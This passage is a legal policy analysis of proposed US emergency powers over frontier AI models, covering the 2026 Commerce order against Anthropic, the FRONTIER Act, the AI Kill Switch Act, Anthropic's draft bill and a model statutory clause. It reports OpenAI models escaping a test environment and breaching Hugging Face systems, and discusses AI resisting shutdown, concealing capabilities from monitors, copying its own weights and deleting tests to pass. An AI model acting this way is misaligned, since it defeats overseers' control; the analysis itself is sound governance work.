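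The government acted after learning of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection is a good one, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. If every model can be jailbroken in some narrow way, and a narrow jailbreak is enough to make a risk "unacceptable", the standard covers every model.

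Lawyers mostly challenged the power that the department claimed. As in the tariff and AIG cases, the wording of the power was easier to challenge than the wording of the danger. Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. But the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority in June. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the statute.

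Others objected to the secrecy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the order or explained why it covered only Anthropic's models. Some observers suspected a connection with the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of the company. At a House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said the department had evaluated the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department.

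On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in talks with the company. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed. The department thus used a finding about two models to obtain promises about future ones. A vague trigger makes such bargaining easy, because the company cannot point to a condition that would oblige the government to stop.

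### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated for months before publishing a discussion draft in June. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan cited the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities as a reason for supporting the draft. They introduced a revised bill in July.

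The bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is in turn "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
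- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The two numerical thresholds work differently from a bank's capital ratio. A regulator can read the ratio in the bank's accounts, whereas the Secretary has to predict how many people a future incident would hurt. A prediction of 60 casualties satisfies the trigger and one of 40 does not, but nobody can measure which is right. The thresholds still exclude small harms. They also exclude a model that contributes to many separate attacks with ten victims each, whatever the total, because they apply to each incident separately. The definition of property leaves out "the loss of value of equity", so if an AI model set off a stock market crash, falling share prices alone would not satisfy the trigger.

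The FRONTIER Act handles uncertainty better than the banking statutes do. The systemic risk exception requires the Treasury Secretary to find that serious harm "would" follow, whereas the Act requires only a "material" risk of harm, so an honest official can make the finding while admitting that the disaster may never happen. But the Act does not define how large a risk must be to be material. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a million deaths. An official who considers only the probability might call the risk immaterial, while one who multiplies it by the harm would see an expected loss of a thousand lives. The Act's definition for the routine assessment of models includes an instruction to consider both "probability and magnitude", but its definition for emergencies does not.

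"Present or impending" is the most open phrase, because it describes the risk and not the harm. Literally, a risk is present if it exists today, even if the disaster it threatens is years away. A model that could help someone build a weapon by 2030 presents that risk now. On this reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing. A judge might reject the reading because Congress presumably meant the word to add something, and under *Loper Bright* the judge's interpretation would prevail over the Secretary's. A later clause gives mixed evidence. It allows the Secretary to skip advance notice if "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" leaves no time for it, which implies that some imminent risks do leave time.

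Any dispute about Fable 5 under this bill would have centred on the phrase "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that help is publicly available if a rival's public model also gives it. The bill separately excludes information that anyone can find elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's comparison with other models would therefore fail under the exclusion but might succeed under the first item in the list above. The Secretary would also have had to connect a few minor software flaws to 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, a link that the June letter did not need. He might have done so by considering what the model could do without its safeguards, as well as what the demonstration found.

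The Secretary has authority only over frontier models, which are defined by a separate threshold. They are models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, evidently 10^26 operations. An official may raise this threshold but not lower it. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) expected that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If that happens, dangerous models will be under the threshold and the department will have no authority over them. The bill extends an existing order to models later trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, but this helps only after a first order has been issued.

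A developer could also contest its coverage by pointing to a drafting error. The posted text defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)" of section 2, but that section has only numbered paragraphs. A court could probably resolve this easily by reading the reference as the twelfth paragraph, since *l* is the twelfth letter and that paragraph defines a frontier model.

### Up to 45 days without a judge

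The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The longest version of the timetable looks like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy and the reasons |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
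| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless renewed |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the evidence and bears the burden of proving that it is adequate. The bill seems to allow a final order even if the decision is slightly late. But if the Secretary has not decided by the time the provisional order lapses on day 45, no final order can follow. A long delay therefore works against the government, whereas under the orderly liquidation authority it helps the government.

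No court can review the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets it lapse instead, the developer never gets a ruling on whether the facts justified it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have had the same effect and ended before any judge reviewed it. The public might not have seen it either, because the Secretary is required to publish only final orders. Anthropic would still have been better off in some respects, because a provisional order must describe the dangerous conduct "with reasonable particularity", state the conditions for lifting the order, and identify anything the developer could do to fix the problem. The Secretary also cannot repeat the order on the same facts.

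The bill lets a developer go to court early only to argue that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. This narrow wording may not cover a claim about how officials used a power, such as the one in August, when a California judge ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A judge might hear such a claim anyway, because courts are reluctant to bar constitutional claims unless Congress is very clear, as *Webster v. Doe* showed.

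A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. Only the federal district court in Washington can review it, and only for arbitrariness or legal error. The order stays in force unless that court suspends it. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

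The Secretary makes all these decisions alone. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult, but the Secretary appoints that official and need not follow the advice. Unlike the systemic risk exception and Ackerman's scheme, the bill requires no vote, so the expiry dates don't restrain a Secretary who is willing to sign again.

The Secretary also does not have to find that an order would reduce the danger, or weigh what users would lose. If copies of a model are already circulating, suspending the developer's own service might achieve little, yet the trigger would still be met. The required technical assessment is a useful check because it must apply any methods that the Secretary has published. MetLife's case showed that published criteria give challengers a definite standard to hold an agency to. But a Secretary who wants more discretion could avoid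 this constraint by not publishing any methods.

Section 8 would also be "the exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this clause applies depends on the reason officials give for a restriction. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A government lawyer could call that espionage and go on using export controls, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophe was a "substantial part" of the real reason. If a court reads "imminent catastrophic risk" broadly, the Secretary can issue more emergency orders, but other officials can use fewer of their existing powers to restrict models.

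### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a July bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu, looks backward. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, must determine that a "covered incident has occurred". The Secretary may then order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. The bill lists these incidents, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

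- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a mechanism for monitoring or shutting it down
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs

Here the numbers measure events that have already happened. Officials can count the dead and estimate the damage, though they may have to argue over whether the AI system caused them. The bills don't define "economic damages". If the term covers lost business, a faulty update to a widely used system might pass $100 million within hours.

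The other three kinds of incident require no harm, which reduces the risk that a trigger requiring a past incident will miss the first catastrophe. For example, officials gain their powers when a system resists an order to shut down, even if nobody has been hurt. The main gap is deliberate misuse by people. If a terrorist is using a model to design a pathogen and the model is doing as asked, officials may have to wait until ten people have died. The jailbreak behind the June order would probably not have qualified either. Nobody had reported deaths or a system out of control, and officials would have had to argue about whether the researchers' work was structured testing.

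False alarms are the larger problem. In a loss-of-control scenario, the system "pursues" a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples, such as a system that obtains its own model weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, do not limit the definition, because the bill introduces them with "including". A coding assistant that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests has arguably pursued an unintended goal. With millions of people using such systems, incidents of this sort would happen constantly, and almost any large developer would meet the trigger at almost any time.

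The open-textured words are also ones that usually describe people. "Conceal" normally implies that someone knows a fact and means to hide it. An AI system might leave a step out of its log because of a fault, because its training rewarded short logs, or because the omission helped it avoid a monitor. The word's ordinary meaning does not settle which of these cases count as concealment. Whether a goal is unintended depends on what the developer or operator intended, so the company under investigation will often be the main witness on that question.

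Nearly all the restraint therefore comes from the word "proportionate". The order must suit the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which a judge can test. The coding assistant's behaviour, for example, could justify restricting a feature but hardly a complete shutdown. The bill's procedural limits are weaker. It requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it, and it gives the order no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill names no standard of review, so the general test of arbitrariness would presumably apply.

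Coverage again depends on numerical thresholds. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, "at the prevailing market price" of cloud computing. As that price falls, a model that would cost $120 million to develop this year might cost $90 million next year and no longer be covered. The effect of the early stock market circuit breakers changed in a similar way because they were set in points. Lieu's bill does at least require the department to update the definition every year. A company must also offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which seems to leave out a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, whereas the FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use.

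### Anthropic's draft

After the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The casualty and damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, and both bills follow California law. If Stanciuc's list of causes is complete, it is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, since it leaves out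 chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as extortion.

The larger difference is who makes the finding. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order that the developer may later challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and prove its case there. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the models.

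| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured; more than $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths; at least $100 million in economic damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured; more than $1 billion in damage |
| What they measure | A predicted incident | A past incident | A predicted incident |
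| Main open words | "Foreseeable", "material", "present or impending", "meaningful human oversight", "evading control" | "Unintended", "concealment", "intention", "goal", "proportionate" | "Foreseeable", "imminent", escape from control |
| Who first applies them | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge |
| Role of the courts | Review for arbitrariness or legal error, after a final order | Review on request, with no stated standard | Decide whether to block the model |

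Judges no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means, so "without deference" would mainly affect how they review the facts and the forecast. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would ask whether the Secretary had reasoned sensibly about the chance of 50 casualties. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to estimate that chance, probably after hearing opposing experts from the government and the developer.

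### The argument over the draft

Safety advocates were angry about this procedure. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving it available. The government would surely tell the judge about that harm. But an instruction that lists only the harms of blocking makes a judge less likely to block the model, and a developer could appeal on the ground that the judge had neglected those harms.

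Critics also doubted that the department would learn of dangers in time. The draft requires evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they need no licence, can certify themselves, and may take payment from the company they evaluate as long as it does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law whenever changes in the technology made the old one outdated. He praises the draft's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

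Some advocates went further and said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That seems right for federal officials. In June the Commerce Department needed only a letter to stop a model. The draft would require the department to go to court and would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. It is also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also overrides state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it does not list suspension.

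Anthropic has defended the draft briefly, with a spokesperson saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

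What had happened to Anthropic suggests a fuller defence. Within a few months, one department had excluded it from contracts under a finding that a judge later called retaliation, and another had shut down its best models by private letter. Hashim thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch", though he does not accept that as an excuse. A developer in that position has good reason to want a judge involved before the order rather than after it. The procedure would protect Anthropic's competitors just as well. It also separates the person who wants the power from the person who decides whether the emergency is real, as Rome's rule for appointing dictators did.

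The difficulty is that a disaster could happen before the court rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster on any given day and that a court takes ten days to rule. The chance of a disaster before the ruling is about 18 percent. If the daily chance is 0.1 percent, it is only about 1 percent, and waiting for a judge looks much more reasonable. But the draft applies only to imminent risks, so the cases that most clearly meet its trigger are those in which waiting is most dangerous. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by letting the Secretary act first, but a mistaken or spiteful order can then stay in force for up to 45 days.

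A judge can sometimes grant a temporary order within hours, and the draft would be much safer if it let the department ask for one on thin evidence. The 24-hour limit in the orderly liquidation authority would be even faster, but it gives the judge time for only a light review, which is probably not what Anthropic intended. As reported, the draft protects developers against false alarms better than either bill does, but it is also more likely to miss real emergencies.

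### Where the proposals stand

As of the start of December 2026, there were no reports that either chamber had passed any of these texts. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if Congress does not enact them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

In September the most promising bill was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, were preparing with John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to sources, it was the only viable option before 2027. By late October it had apparently stalled. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put their agreement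 on hold. This evidence is thin because it comes second-hand from unnamed sources, and it doesn't show whether the disagreements concerned emergency powers.

House Democrats were meanwhile preparing for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, in case they won the chamber in November, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Lieu was helping to lead the effort. Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department can try to use export controls again. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily.

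## Writing the trigger for an AI emergency finding

Officials had to improvise in June 2026 because no law defined an AI emergency. A drafter writing that definition can borrow much from the financial laws, but officials facing a dangerous model will usually have poorer evidence than officials facing a bank run.

### How far the comparison with finance goes

Like financial emergencies, AI emergencies will probably be rare, fast and unlike one another, and an order that comes too late will do little good. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers three scenarios: a system that speeds up AI research and escapes control, a foreign power stealing a model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. The events of summer 2026 were close to these scenarios but matched none of them. The June order followed a jailbreak that uncovered software flaws.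 In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Even planners who came this close could not have written a reliable list of triggers, which favours a general standard.

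Financial emergencies are a poor guide to the evidence officials would have in an AI emergency. In March 2023 officials could watch bank share prices and the cost of insuring against default, which combined the opinions of thousands of investors with money at stake. No price measures how dangerous an AI model is. A developer's share price reflects its expected profits, so it could rise on news that its model can do something alarming.

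Developers also hold most of the test results and logs for a new model, which they want to sell. Bank examiners could ask for current withdrawal figures over a weekend and knew what the figures meant. Wasil and colleagues proposed regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained experts, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Inspectors would still need good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one blueprint for a federal AI law relies on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits whose methods do not yet exist.

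Finally, there is no long record of past AI disasters. GAO could estimate a bank's chance of failing within a year because hundreds of banks had failed. An evaluator who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 3 percent is giving an opinion, and another competent evaluator might say 0.3 percent.

An AI law therefore has to help officials collect evidence before they make a finding. The financial laws did not have to do this, because supervisors were already inside the banks.

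### Numbers that age

Numerical triggers go out of date faster in AI than in banking. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models could barely write code a few years ago, and in 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Suppose a drafter a few years ago had set the trigger at an AI model finding one serious flaw without help. That would have seemed remote at the time, but Mythos Preview has since found thousands. A higher count would also go out of date if models keep improving. Whether there is an emergency also depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws, so a count alone is not enough. A trigger set at a fixed test score will produce more false alarms as defences improve.

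Thresholds for computing power tend to err the other way. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at about 10^26 operations, while Anthropic proposed 10^25 in June, along with a minimum for revenue or research spending. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years, and the Act would no longer cover it. The Act also requires officials to account for efficiency gains when they set the threshold, but such gains call for a lower threshold and officials can only raise it.

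Developers' own thresholds are not a ready substitute. Several companies promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that these levels differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has reached one. A law that adopted these levels would apply different triggers to similar models and reward the developer that set the highest one.

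*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses outdated thresholds by asking developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached. A legislature can also make its numerical thresholds expire after a year or two unless they are renewed, and keep a general standard that remains in force if they lapse.

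### One model or the whole country

All three American proposals authorize orders against a particular developer's model, and a FRONTIER Act order must name both the developer and the model. Section 13(3), by contrast, describes general conditions and requires no finding about any one firm. A nationwide AI finding of that kind would need its own statutory text, because under these bills officials could cover every developer only by issuing each one a separate order based on separate facts.

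A finding about one model is easier to prove and to answer, and it burdens only one company. But the danger may come from several models at once, or from attacks that nobody can trace to a model. Officials may also need to do more than stop a model, such as pay for urgent software repairs or collect reports from every developer.

A small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives some support for having both a nationwide finding and a finding about a single model. The researchers rated 13 government capabilities against a set of imagined AI crises. Mobilising institutions was among the most widely useful, but it decided the outcome in only 4 percent of the crises. Restricting a model's deployment was decisive in 32 percent, more than any other capability. The researchers did the rating themselves, at most twice for each capability, and they consider the ranking tentative. If it is roughly right,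 a nationwide finding should release money and staff and impose duties to report, and a finding about one model should give the government the power to stop it. Because the nationwide powers would be mild, the text for that finding could use a phrase as loose as "unusual and exigent circumstances" without much danger.

### Harm done or harm foreseen

A trigger that requires past harm gives a court facts to examine, and an official can't meet it with speculation. The obvious drawback is that the official can't make the finding until somebody has been hurt.

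*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such triggers miss incidents. The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents, considering at each step what evidence officials would have had at the time. Five incidents called for a full response and two for an alert. The other three were screened out, including an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison.

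Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with existing laws. Under California's law on frontier models, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but usually not what the thief does next, so it may never learn that it has a duty to report. Gomez and colleagues would act before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. They take the idea from global health rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for more.

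The exercise is better evidence about misses than about false alarms, because nearly everything the researchers tested was already a recognised incident. A fair test of false alarms would include thousands of ordinary days on which AI systems did odd but harmless things. Meeting their criteria also triggers only international coordination, which does far less harm when mistaken than shutting down a model that businesses depend on.

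A drafter can list a few warning events, such as a model's escape, that support a finding of future harm but are not required for one. Officials can then cite a listed event in the most common cases and still act on a danger that is not on the list.

### How likely and how soon

The systemic risk exception requires a finding that harm "would" follow, which tempts officials to claim more certainty than they have. A stated percentage looks more honest but requires someone to estimate it. The British government leaves out of its national risk assessment any risk it judges less likely than one in 100,000 a year, and emerging risks more than two years off. Mengesha and colleagues object that this excludes the new and uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. Their objection applies to any minimum likelihood, because officials can rarely support a number for something that has never happened.

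Without a minimum probability, though, an official could justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people is 1,000 expected deaths, and nobody can disprove that probability. "Substantial risk" is a reasonable compromise if the law requires officials to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm together and to explain how it would happen.

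"Imminent" is ambiguous because it can refer to the date of the harm or to the last chance to prevent it. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, and the first serious misuse is probably a year away. The harm isn't imminent by date, but nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them, so officials have to act by Friday to prevent it. A drafter should ask directly whether waiting would lose the chance to prevent the harm. This test is close to Poole's account of "exigent", under which officials may skip the usual permission only when there is no time to get it.

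### What the numbers do

The FRONTIER Act sets minimum casualty and damage figures, which prevent the emergency power from being used for minor troubles but miss harm that builds up from many small incidents. Gomez and colleagues describe how the AI model Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. The total harm was plainly serious, even though no single image was a disaster. European rules address this problem by requiring financial firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause.

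A number can instead create a presumption, which officials or the developer may rebut, or serve as one factor among several. The choice should depend on what the number measures. If it counts something that has happened, such as deaths or a break-in, both sides can check it, so it can safely create a presumption. If it is a forecast, a presumption would give control of the emergency power to whoever makes the estimate, so the number should be only one factor.

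Drafters also have to consider how developers will behave when they are close to meeting the trigger. Investors withdrew money from money market funds before the funds reached their published limit, and a developer that expects a suspension might hurry to release its model first. Milder steps at lower levels would reduce that incentive. China's 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies set out four levels of severity, according to Zhang and colleagues. An American law could likewise allow inspection on weak evidence and suspension only on strong evidence.

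### Who decides, and on what record

A single official can act within an hour, but can also act out of spite. Requiring a second cabinet member to agree adds only a limited check, since both answer to the same President. A small technical panel whose members are appointed to fixed terms before any crisis would be a stronger check. The members would be independent only as far as the courts let Congress limit the President's power to dismiss them.

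A panel needs a rule for acting when members are absent, like the one the Federal Reserve relied on when it lent to Bear Stearns. It also needs a steady supply of information. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed evaluators to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, and that rule is useful whoever makes the finding.

The record should contain the same things as a good bank finding. But an AI developer may change or retire a model within weeks, and then nobody can repeat the tests. The developer should have to keep the exact version and its logs, as the AI Kill Switch Act already requires after an order.

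### When it ends and what a court may review

Short terms suit AI orders better than they suit bank guarantees, because a developer can switch a suspended model back on. The developer still loses customers during the suspension, and some won't return. Short terms could also be dangerous if the law doesn't allow an order to be extended while the risk remains.

Congress could decide on extensions, each requiring a larger majority than the last, as Ackerman proposed, but a divided Congress might let an order lapse for reasons unrelated to the danger. A court is slower to start but has to rule.

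If courts cannot review the emergency finding for 45 days, a bad order can do most of its damage before any review. But requiring them to decide everything afresh would leave a judge with no technical training to estimate the chance of a disaster. It seems better for the judge to decide afresh whether the reported events took place, which is ordinary work for a court, and to ask only whether the forecast based on them was reasonable.

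### A model clause

The following text is an illustration. It leaves "covered model" to a separate definition and applies to one model at a time.

> (a) *Inquiry.* If the Secretary has reason to suspect that a covered model creates a risk of severe harm, or that a developer's AI research has sped up suddenly, the Secretary may for 30 days require the developer to keep records, answer questions and admit inspectors.
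>
> (b) *Finding.* The Secretary may issue an order on finding that (1) a covered model creates a substantial risk of severe harm; (2) slower measures would probably come too late to prevent the harm; and (3) the order would reduce the risk and probably prevent more harm than it causes.
>
> (c) *Measures.* An order may only suspend or restrict the model's development, use or release, or require anyone whose computers run the model to isolate or stop it. It may go no further than the risk requires.
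>
> (d) *Harm and risk.* "Severe harm" means death or serious injury to 50 people, $1 billion in damage, or an equivalent combination, counting linked incidents together. The Secretary shall weigh the likelihood and the size of the harm together.
>
> (e) *Presumption.* The Secretary shall presume a substantial risk, unless the evidence shows otherwise, if the model (1) has, without permission, copied itself onto or broken into computers outside its developer's control, including during a test; or (2) has caused severe harm in the past year. This subsection expires after two years unless the Panel renews it.
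>
> (f) *Agreement and record.* Two of the three members of the Technical Panel must agree in writing. If the Secretary cannot reach two members, an order may last 72 hours without their agreement. The finding must state the evidence, the path to harm, its estimated likelihood, the alternatives considered and a forecast that later events can test.
>
> (g) *End and review.* An order lapses after 30 days. The Secretary may renew it twice on new findings. After that, only a court that finds the risk still present may extend it. The developer may sue at once, and the court shall rule within ten days. The court shall decide for itself what the law means and whether the events in (e) occurred, and shall set aside the Secretary's other findings if they are arbitrary.

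The list of measures, the panel and the expiry date provide most of the restraint, because the financial record suggests that the word "substantial" will not stop an official who wants to act. The inquiry power has the loosest trigger because it does the least damage when misused, although a hostile Secretary could still use it to harass a developer for weeks.

Readers who fear abuse more than delay could replace subsection (g) with this:

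> (g) *Court approval.* An order lapses after 72 hours unless a federal judge, after hearing the developer, finds within that time that the conditions in (b) hold. The judge shall weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of leaving it in use. An approved order lasts 30 days, and the Secretary may seek approval again.

If the judge does not rule, the result here is release, whereas under the orderly liquidation authority it is approval. The instruction to weigh both harms addresses Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's draft. Officials can still act before a hearing, so they can respond to an emergency that unfolds in an afternoon. But they have less time to build a case, and after three days they may have little more than a strong suspicion.

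### Five invented cases

The table shows whether each text would let officials restrict or stop a model, assuming that the text covers the model and its developer except where noted below.

| Case | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployed model copies itself out; no one is hurt | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes, unless rebutted |
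| A model does the same during a test and breaches another company | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, unless rebutted |
| Evaluators put a 3% chance on 10,000 deaths within a month | Probably | No | Disputed | Probably |
| Three linked incidents cause 40 deaths and $900 million in damage | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless rebutted |
| Automated AI research speeds up suddenly, with no identified path to harm | No | No | Unclear | Inquiry only |

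**The escaped copy.** The FRONTIER Act's listed events include evading the developer's control, but the Secretary must also foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from it. The likely harm depends on what the copy can do. The forecast is much easier to defend if the copy can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's models did in July, than if it is an average office assistant. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would face the same question. Hashim says that draft has ways to handle containment failures, but doesn't say whether they include a power to stop the model.

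The Kill Switch Act clearly applies, because one of its examples of lost control is a model that obtains its own weights without permission in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. But the Act's orders go to the company, and the copy is now running on someone else's computer. A FRONTIER Act order has a similar gap, because it binds the developer and those who knowingly act together with it, which would hardly describe a cloud firm that rented out a server without knowing what was on it. The model clause therefore reaches anyone whose computers run the model.

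Its presumption will sometimes be wrong. If the developer had already published the weights, one more copy adds little danger, and the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that.

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". A developer whose test went wrong would argue that the exclusion covers the whole episode because it began in a test. The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an environment the model has left is not controlled. The government has the better argument, particularly about damage at a company that never agreed to take part. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the developer could still argue that this phrase covers the episode.

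OpenAI's July incident would raise this question. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Lieu cited it as a reason for the bill. The bill's text is dated July 13, so he may have finished the wording before the incident became public. Adding "unless the system affects anything outside the test" would resolve the question.

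The FRONTIER Act has no exclusion for tests, and it covers development as well as deployment. The breach is also another event the Act lists, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The case for a finding is therefore stronger than it was for the escaped copy, though the Secretary must still foresee damage on the required scale. Anthropic's draft reportedly requires the same of the judge. Under the model clause, officials would presume the risk from the break-in alone. That presumption could apply to a coding assistant that guesses a colleague's password, so officials would have to accept rebuttals readily in small cases.

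**The 3 percent forecast.** A 3 percent chance of 10,000 deaths is 300 expected deaths. Most people would call that risk both material and substantial, and a month is soon. So the FRONTIER Act and the model clause probably both apply if the Secretary believes the estimate, though the Act also requires the deaths to come from one incident of a listed kind. If other evaluators put the chance at 0.3 percent, the expected toll drops to 30, and a careful Secretary might start with an inquiry.

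Under Anthropic's draft, the dispute would be over the word "imminent". The forecast would qualify if a judge read the word as "soon", but not if the judge read it as "likely to happen", because the chance is only 3 percent. The judge would not have to defer to the evaluators. If the risk is spread evenly over the month, it is about 0.1 percent a day, so waiting ten days for a ruling carries about a 1 percent chance of the disaster. Since the disaster would kill 10,000 people, that is about 100 expected deaths. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could do nothing on the forecast alone, because no incident has occurred.

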